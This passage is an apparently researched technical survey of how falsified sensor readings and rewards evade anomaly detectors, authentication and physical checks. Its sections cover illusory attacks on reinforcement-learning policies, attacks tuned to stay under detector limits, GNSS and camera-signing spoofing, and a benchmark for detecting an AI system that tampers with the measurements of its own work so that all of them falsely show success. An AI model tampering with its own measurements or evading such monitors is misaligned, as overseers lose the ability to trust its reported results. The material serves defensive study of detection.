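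For longer tasks, the perfect attack falsifies the starting position and then simulates what would follow. In one task, a policy must balance a pole on a cart. If the pole leans slightly left, the attacker shows it leaning equally far to the right. The attacker then feeds the policy's actions into a simulator and shows the policy the simulated pole instead of the real one. The simulated pole responds normally to every push, while the real pole falls over. The method relies on left and right starts being equally likely.

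Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers by reinforcement learning. Each attacker earns reward for reducing the policy's performance and receives a penalty when an observation differs from what the previous observation and action would lead to. The training procedure raises the penalty whenever the attack becomes too easy to detect. The learned attacks could change each observation by at most 0.2, on a scale where the largest value is 1, while the perfect attacks had no such limit.

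The table compares both with an ordinary attack that is not designed to avoid detection. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the percentage of episodes that an automatic detector flagged. Rewards can be compared only within a row.

| Simulated task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
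| Swing a pendulum upright | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Two-legged runner | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| One-legged hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged perfect attacks about as often as clean episodes, but the perfect attack on the hopper did fairly little damage, since showing a mirrored start does not mislead every policy equally. The learned attack on the runner raised no alarms in 200 episodes. With a normal false alarm rate of 3.1%, the chance of this is about 0.2%, so an operator who counted alarms might have become suspicious.

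People also had trouble detecting the learned illusory attack. Ten graduate students watched short clips of the cart and the pendulum and said whether each system behaved like the one in an introductory video. They flagged 34% of clean clips, 32% of clips with the illusory attack and 81% of clips with the ordinary attack. However, the cart clips lasted just ten frames, and with roughly a hundred judgements of each kind, the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points.

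These results concern the inputs of a policy that has stopped learning, but they also suggest what would happen to a reward calculated from the same false observations. In the pendulum task, that reward would average about −189 under the perfect attack, as if there were no attack, while the true reward was −1,205.

Tampering that leaves no trace in the readings cannot teach the system a policy of the attacker's choosing. If everything the system tries produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as it would without tampering, the system will learn what it would have learned anyway. To change what it learns, the attacker has to make some behaviours earn a different reward than they otherwise would. A defender with clean records of the same behaviours could find that difference.

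### What each method requires

*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* classifies attackers by what they know about the system, which data they can read, and which data they can change. On that basis, the four methods make quite different demands:

| Method | Knowledge | Control over readings | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent false data | The equations that connect the readings | Enough sensors to satisfy those equations | The false readings must change together |
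| Replay | What normal operation looks like | Every reading that would contradict the recording | The recording must fit the current situation |
| Slow drift | The alarm threshold and the speed of recalibration | One sensor, if nothing cross-checks it | Often weeks or months |
| Perfect illusory attack | An accurate simulator, and the system's actions as they happen | All observations from the first step | A new false observation at every step |

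Someone who warms a thermometer or hangs a photograph in front of a lens can meet few of these requirements. An intruder on the data link could meet most of them, but would still need the simulator for an illusory attack. Accurate simulators exist for balancing a pole, but it is much harder to produce a convincing live video of a cluttered kitchen that responds to a robot's movements.

### A policy that improves also changes the readings

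A power grid obeys the same physical laws every day. Franzmeyer and colleagues attacked fixed policies, so their detector could learn from clean episodes what normal observations look like. But a policy in training keeps changing its behaviour, which produces many new readings even when nobody interferes.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the robot rarely opened the drawer before training and usually did so afterwards. A detector based on the early episodes would have treated an open drawer as unusual, and might have raised more alarms as the robot improved. If operators had then updated the detector with recent episodes, it would have accepted frequent successes as normal, whether they were real or faked with a photograph of an open drawer.

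Training can make the false successes from an unchanging reflection more frequent, so the attacker does not have to increase the interference gradually. On a graph of observed reward, this would look like ordinary progress.

Checks based on physics are less affected by learning. A robot arm obeys the same laws of motion whatever its policy, so software can compare each image with the movement that should have produced it. This would expose a photograph that stays still while the arm moves. But the software may predict poorly for movements that weren't in its data, and the arm learns partly by trying such movements.

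Rewards are harder to check than positions. An arm's position at one moment limits where it can be at the next, but the reward in one state may not help predict the reward in another. When a robot first reaches a new state and receives a high score, one cannot tell from the score alone whether the robot has found a better way to do the task or a place where the camera is wrong.

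## How much do anomaly detectors catch?

Anomaly detectors raise an alarm when sensor readings differ too much from what a system normally produces. An attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping the readings close to normal, but this limits what the attack can achieve. Judging a detector therefore requires knowing both how many attacks it catches and how much damage an undetected attack can still do.

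### Predict, subtract, raise an alarm

Many detectors in control engineering use residuals, the differences between actual and predicted readings. For example, when the inlet valve of a water tank opens, the level should rise at a rate that depends on the flow and the tank's area. If the sensor reports a flat level instead, this produces a residual.

Noise makes small residuals normal. The chi-squared test allows for this by comparing each residual with its usual spread. For one sensor, it calculates

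(r / σ)²

where r is the residual and σ is its standard deviation in normal operation. If the noise follows a bell curve, this number exceeds 6.63 for 1% of normal readings, so engineers who can accept that many false alarms would set the limit there. For several sensors the formula becomes rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r lists the residuals and the matrix Σ describes how much they vary, separately and together. If two drawer sensors usually err in the same direction, the test reacts more strongly when one reads high and the other low.

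A test that judges each reading separately is poor at detecting small, persistent errors. If tampering adds one standard deviation to every reading, the share of readings that trigger the alarm rises only from 1% to about 6%. The cumulative-sum test adds up the evidence instead:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

S starts at 0. The allowance b is slightly larger than the average size of a normal residual, so S keeps falling back to 0 in normal operation. When S passes a limit, the alarm goes off and S resets to 0.

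Suppose b is 0.5, the limit is 5 and there is no noise. A constant residual of 1 raises S by 0.5 at each step, so S reaches 5 at step 10 and passes it at step 11. A constant residual of 0.5 never raises S.

Noise makes hiding harder for attackers who can only shift the readings, for example by warming a thermometer. If normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average size is about 0.4. Adding 0.5 to every reading leaves the noise in place and raises the average size to about 0.58. S then climbs by roughly 0.08 per step, and the alarm goes off after 50 to 60 steps on average. An attacker who can replace the readings and calculate the predictions, as an intruder on the data link may be able to do, can hold the residual at exactly 0.5 and avoid the alarm.

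### The two-action attack under a cumulative test

In the earlier two-action example, A's true reward was 1.0 and B's was 0.6, so lowering A's reading by 0.5 made the learner prefer B. Suppose a detector with b = 0.5 predicts both true rewards correctly. The size of the residual is 0.5 after A and 0 after B, so S stays at 0 throughout the attack.

The rule does limit the attacker's total. S is never smaller than the sum of |r| − b over all the steps so far, so if the alarm stays silent for n steps,

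total distortion ≤ b × n + limit

Over 10,000 rounds, this allows 5,005 units of distortion, and the attack needs only 100. The attacker can also make large falsifications if clean rounds separate them. A single residual of 5.5 raises S to exactly its limit of 5, and ten clean rounds bring it back to 0, so the attacker could lower A's reward by 5.5 in every eleventh round without triggering an alarm.

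Keeping a separate sum for each action would close this gap. With b = 0.5, the detector would still allow 105 units of distortion over 200 tries of A, just enough for the attack. With b = 0.3, it would allow an average distortion of 0.3 + 5/n over n tries of A. The attacker needs an average above 0.4 to make A look worse than B, so the attack works only while the learner has tried A fewer than 50 times. But a learner that already prefers B may take a long time to try A that often. And if normal residuals have an average size of 0.4, an allowance of 0.3 would cause constant false alarms.

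This calculation also assumes the defender already knows what each action should earn, which would leave little to learn. In practice, a detector can more easily check readings that physical laws constrain, such as positions and temperatures, than the reward itself. Even then, it limits how fast an attacker can add false data but does not prevent the attack.

### Damage against false alarms

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, tested detectors in a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage kept the water close to pH 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. The researchers inserted a device between the sensor and the controller to report a falsely high pH, which kept the pump running. A test of single readings and a cumulative-sum test both detected this attack. In a second attack, the pump kept running after the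 command to stop but reported that it had stopped, and only the cumulative-sum test detected the attack. That test also easily detected several random attacks, so by the usual measure it had a detection rate of 100%.

This figure is of little use for judging a detector against an attacker who plans around it. Urbina and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker who knows the prediction model, the test and its limit, and always stays below that limit. The detection rate is then zero by definition, however good the detector is. They proposed instead measuring how much damage the worst undetected attack does per unit of time and how long operators can expect to wait between false alarms. The waiting time is easier to interpret than a percentage. With one check per second, a false alarm rate of only 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

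The best attack against a single-reading test keeps every residual just inside the limit indefinitely. An attacker facing a cumulative test can use up the limit once and must then keep residuals down to b. For example, over 100 steps, a single-reading test with a limit of 2 lets through up to 200 units of distortion, while a cumulative test with b = 0.5 and a limit of 5 lets through up to 55. Most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had used single-reading tests.

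They compared the two tests on a water tank. The controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so an attacker who made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one needed a gap of 0.3 metres to cause an overflow. With the single-reading test, undetected attacks could spill water unless the limit was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The cumulative test could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes, or eight to nine a day. This false-alarm rate is a rough estimate, because it comes from eight hours of clean operation, which would contain only about three false alarms.

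Better predictions also helped. With the most detailed model of the acid stage, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, where the water starts to damage the plant's filters. With a linear model, it took less than three minutes. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against every model. In recordings from a large American water utility, predictions from two closely related signals limited the attacker more than predictions from one, provided that the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. None of these improvements helps against an attack that leaves the residuals at zero.

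Applying this measure to a learned reward would require a different definition of damage. In the plant, damage grows steadily as the pH moves away from 7. For a learner, damage is the true reward it loses after training, which can jump. In the two-action example, lowering A by 0.5 made the learner lose almost 50 times as much true reward as lowering it by 0.3. Reducing the distortion a detector allows may therefore have no effect until the allowed distortion is too small to change the policy, and then stop the attack completely.

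### Detectors that learn what is normal

When engineers cannot write down equations for a system, they can train a detector on recordings of normal operation. Researchers often test such detectors on recordings of attacks on small industrial plants. A common scoring rule called point adjustment can make the detectors look much better than they are, because it counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flagged any one of them.

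With point adjustment, a detector that ignores the data and flags one reading in 200 at random can reach an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.96. Without the adjustment, the same detector scores 0.01. These figures assume that the plant takes one reading per second, each attack lasts ten minutes, and attacks fill 12% of the recording. The detector will then flag at least one reading in 95% of attacks, so its adjusted recall (the share of attack readings that count as detected) is 95%. Its adjusted precision (the share of flagged readings that belong to attacks) is 96%.

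The rule is reasonable in one way, since a single alarm may be enough for an operator to stop an attack. But long attacks and frequent random alarms both raise a detector's score under this rule. The score also doesn't show when the alarm came, which matters for a learned reward. If the alarm comes in the last minute of a ten-minute attack, the learner may already have trained on nine minutes of false rewards.

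In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built detectors for a reinforcement-learning policy that drove a simulated car using the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Three attacks altered these inputs to make the car brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. The detectors monitored the numbers inside the policy's neural network rather than its inputs, and learned only from 500 samples of normal driving.

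The main score was the AUC (also written AUROC), which here is the probability that the detector rates a random attack sample as more unusual than a random normal one. Luo and colleagues used the same kind of measure for Robometer. Against the largest alterations, eight of the 11 detectors scored 1.00 on all three attacks, and the lowest score was 0.90.

Pintor and colleagues also measured how often the car crashed when an alarm made it stop in an emergency lane. Crashes became much rarer, but false alarms may explain part of the drop, because a car that often stops for no reason will avoid some crashes. They had set the detector to raise false alarms on 10% of normal samples, and an episode could last 40 steps. If false alarms at different steps were independent, more than 98% of full-length clean episodes would contain at least one. The real share would probably be lower because consecutive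 steps resemble each other.

The attacks in this experiment did not try to avoid the detector. Pintor and colleagues cite 2017 work in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. Evasion can also be highly effective in reinforcement learning, where Franzmeyer and colleagues trained attackers to stay hidden and their illusory attacks raised hardly more alarms than normal operation did. In both reinforcement learning studies, the attacker falsified a trained policy's observations, so neither study measures how well a detector protects a reward during training.

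### Normal answers for unusual reasons

A reward model might give a high score because it detected an open drawer, or because a planted pattern activated some other part of its network. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed, tries to distinguish these cases by looking for unusual processing inside the model.

The research group EleutherAI tested the idea on language models trained to answer questions in two ways. If a prompt began with "Alice:", the model answered as accurately as it could, and if it began with "Bob:", it used an unreliable rule of thumb. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* reports that a simple detector distinguished the two modes with an average AUROC of 0.95, without any labelled examples of the "Bob" mode. The AUROC was close to 0.99 for the models that had learned the two modes most distinctly.

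Newer methods also do well against backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a model give an answer of the attacker's choosing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares defences on image classifiers after an attacker has altered 5% of the training data. A defence scores higher for stopping the attack and lower for reducing accuracy, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. Over seven attacks on one set of small images, the paper's best method averaged 0.975, compared with 0.931 for the best older defence. Backdoors are more like a corrupted reward model than like a falsified camera. If an attacker replayed a video of a real success, the model would probably process it internally just as it did the original, so such a detector would find nothing unusual.

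### When every measurement agrees and is false

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied a case where comparing measurements with each other does not help detect tampering. An AI system has to achieve some outcome, and several measurements are used to check whether it did. Sometimes all of them indicate success although the outcome never happened. The task is to distinguish these false successes from real ones.

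The benchmark has four text datasets. Each has a trusted part, where the measurements are known to be correct, and an untrusted part, where some may be false. The detector can use the measurements in both parts but has no labels showing which untrusted successes are real.

| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" object in a list | The list's highest shine and hardness, and its printed contents | Programs that use only simple actions |
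| Generated stories | An AI in a story earns a target profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank, and transaction records | Stories in very simple language |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition, which triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and film references | Texts with a separate set of conditions |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of test cases | Programs of at most four lines |

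In one example, the program removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness. It also changes the functions that report shine and printed contents, so all three measurements indicate a diamond. In this dataset's untrusted training data, 40% of examples were real successes, 10% were false successes, and 15% had measurements that contradicted each other.

The most successful method overall used these contradictions. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to separate trusted examples from those with contradictory measurements. Contradictions suggest a tampering attempt that only partly succeeded. The researchers hoped the probe would pick up signs of tampering that are also present when an attempt succeeds completely.

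The score was again an AUROC, here the probability that a random real success ranks above a random false one. To estimate the best achievable score, Roger and colleagues also trained a detector on the true answers, which would not be available in practice.

The probe originally scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. The ceiling on the stories was close to 1, so a clear gap remained. For the diamonds, Roger and colleagues describe their methods as near the ceiling in one passage and not close to it in another. On text properties, the probe beat simpler methods but stayed well below the ceiling, and on function correctness, no method was significantly better than the simplest ones. The accompanying online post, also titled *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, describes the probe as likely to be useful but not robust.

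Later results on two of the datasets were higher. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, trained the same kind of probe and obtained 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect that random differences in training explain most of the improvement and advise against comparing the two sets of figures directly. If they are right, the rise from 0.86 to 0.961 on the stories would mean that the method's performance depends heavily on random details of training.

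Daniels and colleagues also tested their own method, which ignores the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples and disagree confidently on some untrusted ones. One may then learn to detect the real outcome and the other what the measurements show. The method scored within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds and beat the simple methods on the stories. Because it needs no contradictory measurements, it might still work against an AI system that never leaves traces of failed tampering.

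The probe failed on a variant of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. It may have learned to recognise that statement instead of the tampering. Roger and colleagues also wrote or generated their examples and did not train an AI system to tamper, so none of the examples came from a system trying to evade detection.

The benchmark's main limitation for sensor spoofing is that it models tampering by the AI system whose work the measurements check. The text describes the actions that falsify the measurements, so a model has to take the tampering into account to predict the measurements well. When an outsider hangs a photograph in front of a camera, the reward model receives only the resulting images and may contain no information about the photograph that a probe could extract. Roger and colleagues also point out that their approach cannot tell successful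 tampering apart from an AI system protecting its sensors against outsiders, since signs of tampering could appear in both cases.

### Rejecting false successes also rejects real ones

Deciding which rewards to keep requires a threshold on the detector's score. Roger and colleagues show how to set one without knowing the true answers. They fitted two bell curves to the probe's scores on the diamond examples and treated the lower curve as the false successes. They aimed to let 5% of those through, and the threshold actually let through 3.8%.

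A detector can reject many real successes this way. If the scores of real and false successes follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that lets through 5% of false successes rejects about a third of the real ones. With an AUROC of 0.985, it rejects about 8%.

Roger and colleagues consider rejecting real successes less serious than accepting false ones. If correct work earns no reward when it looks suspicious, the AI system has a reason to produce work that both is and looks correct. This makes sense when successes are common, but a robot at the start of training may succeed only rarely.

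The formula that Luo and colleagues used to explain how training changes the shares of different outcomes gives an idea of how much a detector can hinder learning by rejecting real successes. Suppose a robot opens a stiff drawer with a new grip in 1% of attempts and fails in the rest. With rewards of 1 and 0 and λ at 0.2, training raises the share of successes to about 60%. If a detector sets the reward to 0 for a random half of the successes, the average reward for the new grip is 0.5 and its share reaches only about 11%. If the detector rejects every success with that grip, the share stays at 1%.

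Rejections are unlikely to be random. A detector trained on early attempts treats new behaviour as unusual, so it may reject a new grip every time while passing a familiar but clumsy one. Methods that filter training data by comparing it with a forecast have the same problem. Leaving a flagged episode out of training, instead of giving it a reward of 0, avoids teaching the robot that the new grip is bad, but the robot still gets no reward for using it.

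A person could also check the flagged episodes. In the six-hour run of 456 episodes that Fang and colleagues reported, a detector that flagged 10% would have left about 46 to check. The person would need to look at the actual drawer or at images from another camera, because the flagged video might be falsified.

Software could do part of this check if it distinguished faulty measurements from real changes. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) argues that existing methods for explaining anomalies don't make this distinction clearly, and proposes a framework based on a diagram of which quantities affect which others. A false reading changes only the recorded value, while a real change in the quantity also affects whatever depends on it. If the drawer really opened, a second camera should show the objects inside. If only the main camera's picture changed, the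 software should flag that camera as possibly faulty instead of discarding the new grip as an error.

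## What does authentication prove about a reading?

Authentication uses cryptography to check which device produced a reading and whether anyone has altered it since. Unlike an anomaly detector, it doesn't assess whether the value is plausible. A well-designed check would reject an old video of a successful drawer opening sent in place of the live feed, but it would accept the camera's footage of a photograph hung in front of the lens.

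### One frame on its way to the reward model

Suppose the drawer robot's camera shares a secret key K, a long random number, with the host, which is the computer that runs the reward model. For every frame, the camera calculates

tag = MAC(K, camera number, counter, time, frame)

and sends the tag together with everything in the brackets except K. MAC stands for message authentication code. A common kind, HMAC, combines the key with a hash function, which reduces any amount of data to a number of fixed length. Changing one pixel produces a completely different tag, and someone without the key can only guess the new one. With a tag of 128 bits, a guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

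The host passes the frame to the reward model only if all of these checks succeed:

1. The host calculates the tag itself and gets the same result.
2. The counter is higher than in the last frame it accepted from that camera.
3. The time is close to the time on the host's own clock, for example within a tenth of a second.

The counter stops an attacker from sending a frame twice. If an attacker intercepts a frame before it reaches the host and delivers it later, the host can reject it because its time is too old. The camera must remember its counter when it restarts, or the host could accept old frames again. Alternatively, the host can send the camera a fresh random number before each episode, and the camera includes it in every tag. A recording from an earlier episode then contains the wrong number, and the two devices do not need matching clocks.

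Anyone who breaks into the host can use a shared key to forge frames. Digital signatures avoid this because the camera signs frames with a private key that never leaves it, and the host holds only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Signatures suit a camera that serves many computers, or a laboratory that wants to prove later where its training data came from.

Neither method shows what software the camera is running, but device attestation does. A protected chip in the camera calculates a hash of the software at startup. The chip signs the hash along with a random number from the host, and the host compares the hash with that of an approved version. This proves which program is running, but the approved program may still contain mistakes.

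### What gets past the check

The table applies the protocol to various attacks.

| Attack | Does the host accept the data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting a false frame on the data link | No | The attacker cannot calculate the tag |
| Editing a stored frame | No, if the host checks the tag again before training | The edited frame no longer matches its tag |
| Replaying an old recording | No | The counters are too low |
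| Warming the air around a thermometer | Yes | The device correctly signs what it measured |
| Placing a decoy or photograph in view | Yes | The image is genuine |
| Aiming a laser or radio waves at the sensor | Yes | The reading is already false when the device signs it |
| Relaying a genuine satellite signal | Yes | The message has not changed |
| Stealing the key | Yes | The attacker can calculate correct tags |

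Authentication covers data after capture, not the scene or the physical signal that reaches the sensor. If the Paris airport thermometer had signed its readings, the signature on the false peak would have been valid. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues write in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) that once an attacker has changed the signal before digitisation, "no amount of digital security mechanisms after the fact can help".

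A valid tag shows that a frame has not changed since the tag was calculated, so it matters which device calculates it. If the computer receiving the images does so, an attacker who feeds false images into the camera cable gets valid tags for them. If the camera does so, its tags still cover only the frames. An intruder could then change a stored reward from 1 to 5 without detection, unless the host adds its own tag to the reward.

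An attacker on the link can also block genuine frames. Suppose action A succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes and action B in 60 of 100. The attacker blocks 60 of A's successes, and the learner skips incomplete episodes. It is left with 20 successes and 20 failures for A, a success rate of 50%, and so it prefers B. Every frame it trained on was authentic. The counters would reveal that many frames were missing, but the host could not recover what they showed. (Encrypting the frames would make it harder for the attacker to pick out the successes.)

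### Galileo's delayed keys

A satellite cannot share a secret key with every receiver, because any owner of a receiver could then use the key to forge signals. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, solves this by publishing each key only after receivers already have the data it protects. Its service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, or OSNMA, and works as follows:

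1. The operator picks a random key and hashes it again and again to produce a chain, in which Kᵢ = hash(Kᵢ₊₁). Hashing is easy in one direction and practically impossible to reverse, so someone who knows K₅ can calculate K₄ but not K₆.
2. The operator signs the last key in the chain, K₀. Receivers verify this signature with Galileo's public key.
3. The satellites broadcast navigation data, such as their orbits and the time. In the next 30-second block, they broadcast a tag made with a key that nobody outside Galileo knows yet.
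4. One block later, they publish the key. The receiver hashes it until it arrives at K₀ or another key it has already verified, then uses it to check the tag.

The satellites publish the keys in reverse order, starting from the K₀ end, so old keys do not reveal future ones. An attacker could still forge messages with a published key if a receiver treated that key as unpublished. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) therefore require the receiver's clock to agree with Galileo's time to within 30 seconds. A receiver with a less accurate clock may use special tags whose keys come five minutes later. If its clock could be wrong by more than those tags allow, it must not use the service.

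Galileo declared its authentication service, OSNMA, operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (a device that records driving) that supports the service, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The centre says the service helps receivers recognise navigation data that did not come from Galileo, but does not prevent spoofing. The European Union's *Galileo OSNMA Service Definition Document* (2025) says Galileo has no current plans to certify how receivers implement the service.

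*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows on two commercial receivers that the implementation matters. One, made by Septentrio, got the time from internet servers through a protocol without strong authentication. It rejected a replayed signal more than 30 seconds old. The researchers then falsified the servers' replies so that the receiver's clock matched the recording. The receiver measured a difference of 0.061 seconds between its clock and the signal's time, and accepted a signal about 150 seconds old. The other receiver, made by u-blox, accepted one more than two days old.

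Because the clock was wrong, the researchers could also use published keys to forge new data. They made the u-blox receiver report a position in the middle of the Atlantic, 7 metres above their chosen altitude, and the forged data passed all authentication checks. The attack also worked with three other false locations.

The attacker must control the receiver's time source and can set the receiver's clock only to a time in the past. With the researchers' equipment, the attack worked reliably only up to 4 metres away. Wang and colleagues recommend using authenticated time servers and rejecting implausible backward clock jumps.

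### Genuine messages at the wrong time

A receiver with a correct clock can still calculate a false position. It calculates position from the arrival times of the satellites' signals, but OSNMA authenticates only the messages in those signals. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) exploited this gap in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*. Their equipment received the satellite signals near the victim, rebuilt them with a separate delay for each satellite, and retransmitted them. A delay of one microsecond makes a satellite appear about 300 metres further away. Delaying all signals equally would leave the calculated position unchanged, but different delays can move it anywhere the attacker chooses.

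The attack added about 24 milliseconds, far less than the 30 seconds that the clock check allows. With less than $1,500 of radio equipment, the team moved the reported position by almost 4,000 kilometres. The receivers did not check authentication, so the experiment directly confirms only that false arrival times produce false positions. But the attack did not change the messages' contents, so the tags should still have matched.

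The EU guidelines warn that a position calculated from authenticated data "cannot be considered authenticated", because the receiver has not verified the distances to the satellites. Suppose a vehicle is rewarded for reaching its destination. Someone could put an antenna at the destination and relay the satellite signals received there to the vehicle, whose receiver would then report that it had arrived.

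Authentication can make some relays easier to detect, because attackers can't predict the tags and new keys. An attacker who wants to hide the delay has to start transmitting each unpredictable symbol before receiving all of it, and will get the start of some symbols wrong. *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations* (2020) estimates that a receiver could gather enough of these symbols to detect a replay in 15 or 60 seconds, depending on the assumptions. The attacker would need 260 or 2,710 seconds to disguise it. Receivers need signal processing for this in addition to checking the tags.

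Galileo is also preparing to authenticate the signal used to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that satellites will encrypt one signal component and users will download files they can decrypt only with OSNMA keys published later. Testing with encrypted signals began on 3 December 2025, and the centre planned to extend encryption to all but three satellites during 2026. Fernandez Hernandez's roadmap in *Galileo OSNMA* (2025) puts the initial service after 2027. Encryption would prevent an attacker from rebuilding that component from a public code, but relaying the raw radio signal from an antenna at the destination might still work because its encrypted code would be genuine.

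### Signed photographs and the Nikon case

Camera makers use signatures to show where a photograph came from. Many follow the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard. The camera hashes the image and details of how it was taken, then signs the result with its private key. It attaches a certificate, in which the manufacturer or another authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. To check the photograph, software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and traces the certificate back to a trusted authority.

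In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that added this signing function to its Z6 III camera. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. Adam Horshack, a Z6 III owner, found that the camera's multiple exposure mode, which merges several images into one, accepted an image file from a second camera that lacked the signing function. The Z6 III then signed the result.

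Horshack's first signed forgery was a photo of a screenshot. He then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane to Nikon's own file format and inserted it into a file from the second camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the first camera signed an exact digital copy of this picture, and the copy passed validation.

Nikon paused the service and confirmed that it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But cameras that already had a certificate and had not connected to Nikon's online service since then kept signing pictures. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that online validation tools also kept accepting these pictures, because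 the standard procedure did not check for revoked certificates.

Horshack exploited a mistake in Nikon's genuine firmware and did not break any cryptography. Attestation would not have helped, because the camera was running the genuine firmware. A robot's camera could have a similar weakness, such as a test mode that accepts stored images and signs them as live ones. The reward host would also have to check for revoked certificates itself.

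Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to extend the check to the scene with a 3D test that can tell whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. Such a test might expose a photograph of an open drawer in front of a robot's lens, but a solid decoy would pass. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images, so it could suit a reward model that compares "before" and "after" pictures better than one that scores video.

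### Switching the sensor off at random

Some sensors can test the physical signal directly. Lidar, ultrasonic rangefinders and magnetic wheel-speed sensors are active, which means they emit energy and measure what comes back. If such a sensor stops emitting, the returning signal should fade, so a signal that continues must come from somewhere else.

Shoukry and colleagues built this idea into a method called PyCRA. It works in four steps:

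1. Stop emitting at a random moment, for a few milliseconds.
2. Use a model of the sensor to predict how its output ŷ should fade.
3. Calculate the average of (y − ŷ)² over the silence, where y is the measured output.
4. Raise an alarm if this average exceeds a limit based on the sensor's normal noise.

An attacker who notices the silence will try to stop transmitting too, but no equipment can do so instantly. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to disappear. The sensor's own output took 35 milliseconds to fade, which would have hidden the attack. Subtracting the sensor's predicted output exposed the attack.

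The attacker also has to know when to start again. PyCRA makes this harder by resuming at reduced strength after each silence, so that noise hides the change. In theory, halving the strength makes the attacker take four times as long to detect the change with the same reliability. If the attacker has a probability α of starting too early after each silence, the chance of exposing the attack within n silences is at least

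1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 1%, this reaches 63% after 100 silences.

The method can also help the sensor recover the true reading. In one example, a wheel-speed sensor's signal contained a 50 hertz frequency from the wheel and a 120 hertz frequency from an attacker. During a silence, the wheel's signal fades as the model predicts, while the attacker's does not, so software can identify the genuine frequency and keep measuring the speed.

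*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016), a published reply to PyCRA, applied the scheme to a medical drop counter, which monitors an infusion, and bypassed the authentication completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. The attack works because a digital system measures an analog signal only at intervals. If a sensor takes a sample every millisecond and the attacker can notice the silence and stop within a tenth of a millisecond, the false signal may be gone before the next sample. Sampling faster helps the defender only until the attacker gets faster equipment. Resuming at reduced strength does not remove this weakness, because the attacker can still react quickly to the start of the silence and then wait for the full signal to return.

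PyCRA also assumes that nobody has tampered with the object it measures, so it would accept a decoy in front of a lidar. It cannot protect passive sensors, such as thermometers and ordinary cameras, because they emit nothing. A robot with a camera could flash a lamp at random times and check that the image brightens. This would make it harder to pass off an old recording as live, but a photograph in front of the lens would also brighten and pass the check.

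### Adding a secret signal to the actuators

In physical watermarking, the controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks that their effects on the machine's movements appear in the readings. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this as a defence against replay attacks.

At step k, the controller sends the command u(k) + w(k). Here u is the command it would normally send, and w is a secret random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s. In a simple system, w(k) changes the next reading by g × w(k). The detector predicts that reading without taking w(k) into account, calculates the residual r(k+1), and averages over N steps:

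D = (1/N) × Σ w(k) × r(k+1)

D should be close to g × s² when the readings are live and close to 0 when they are a recording, because a recording does not depend on the new random numbers. The detector can raise an alarm when D falls below half of g × s².

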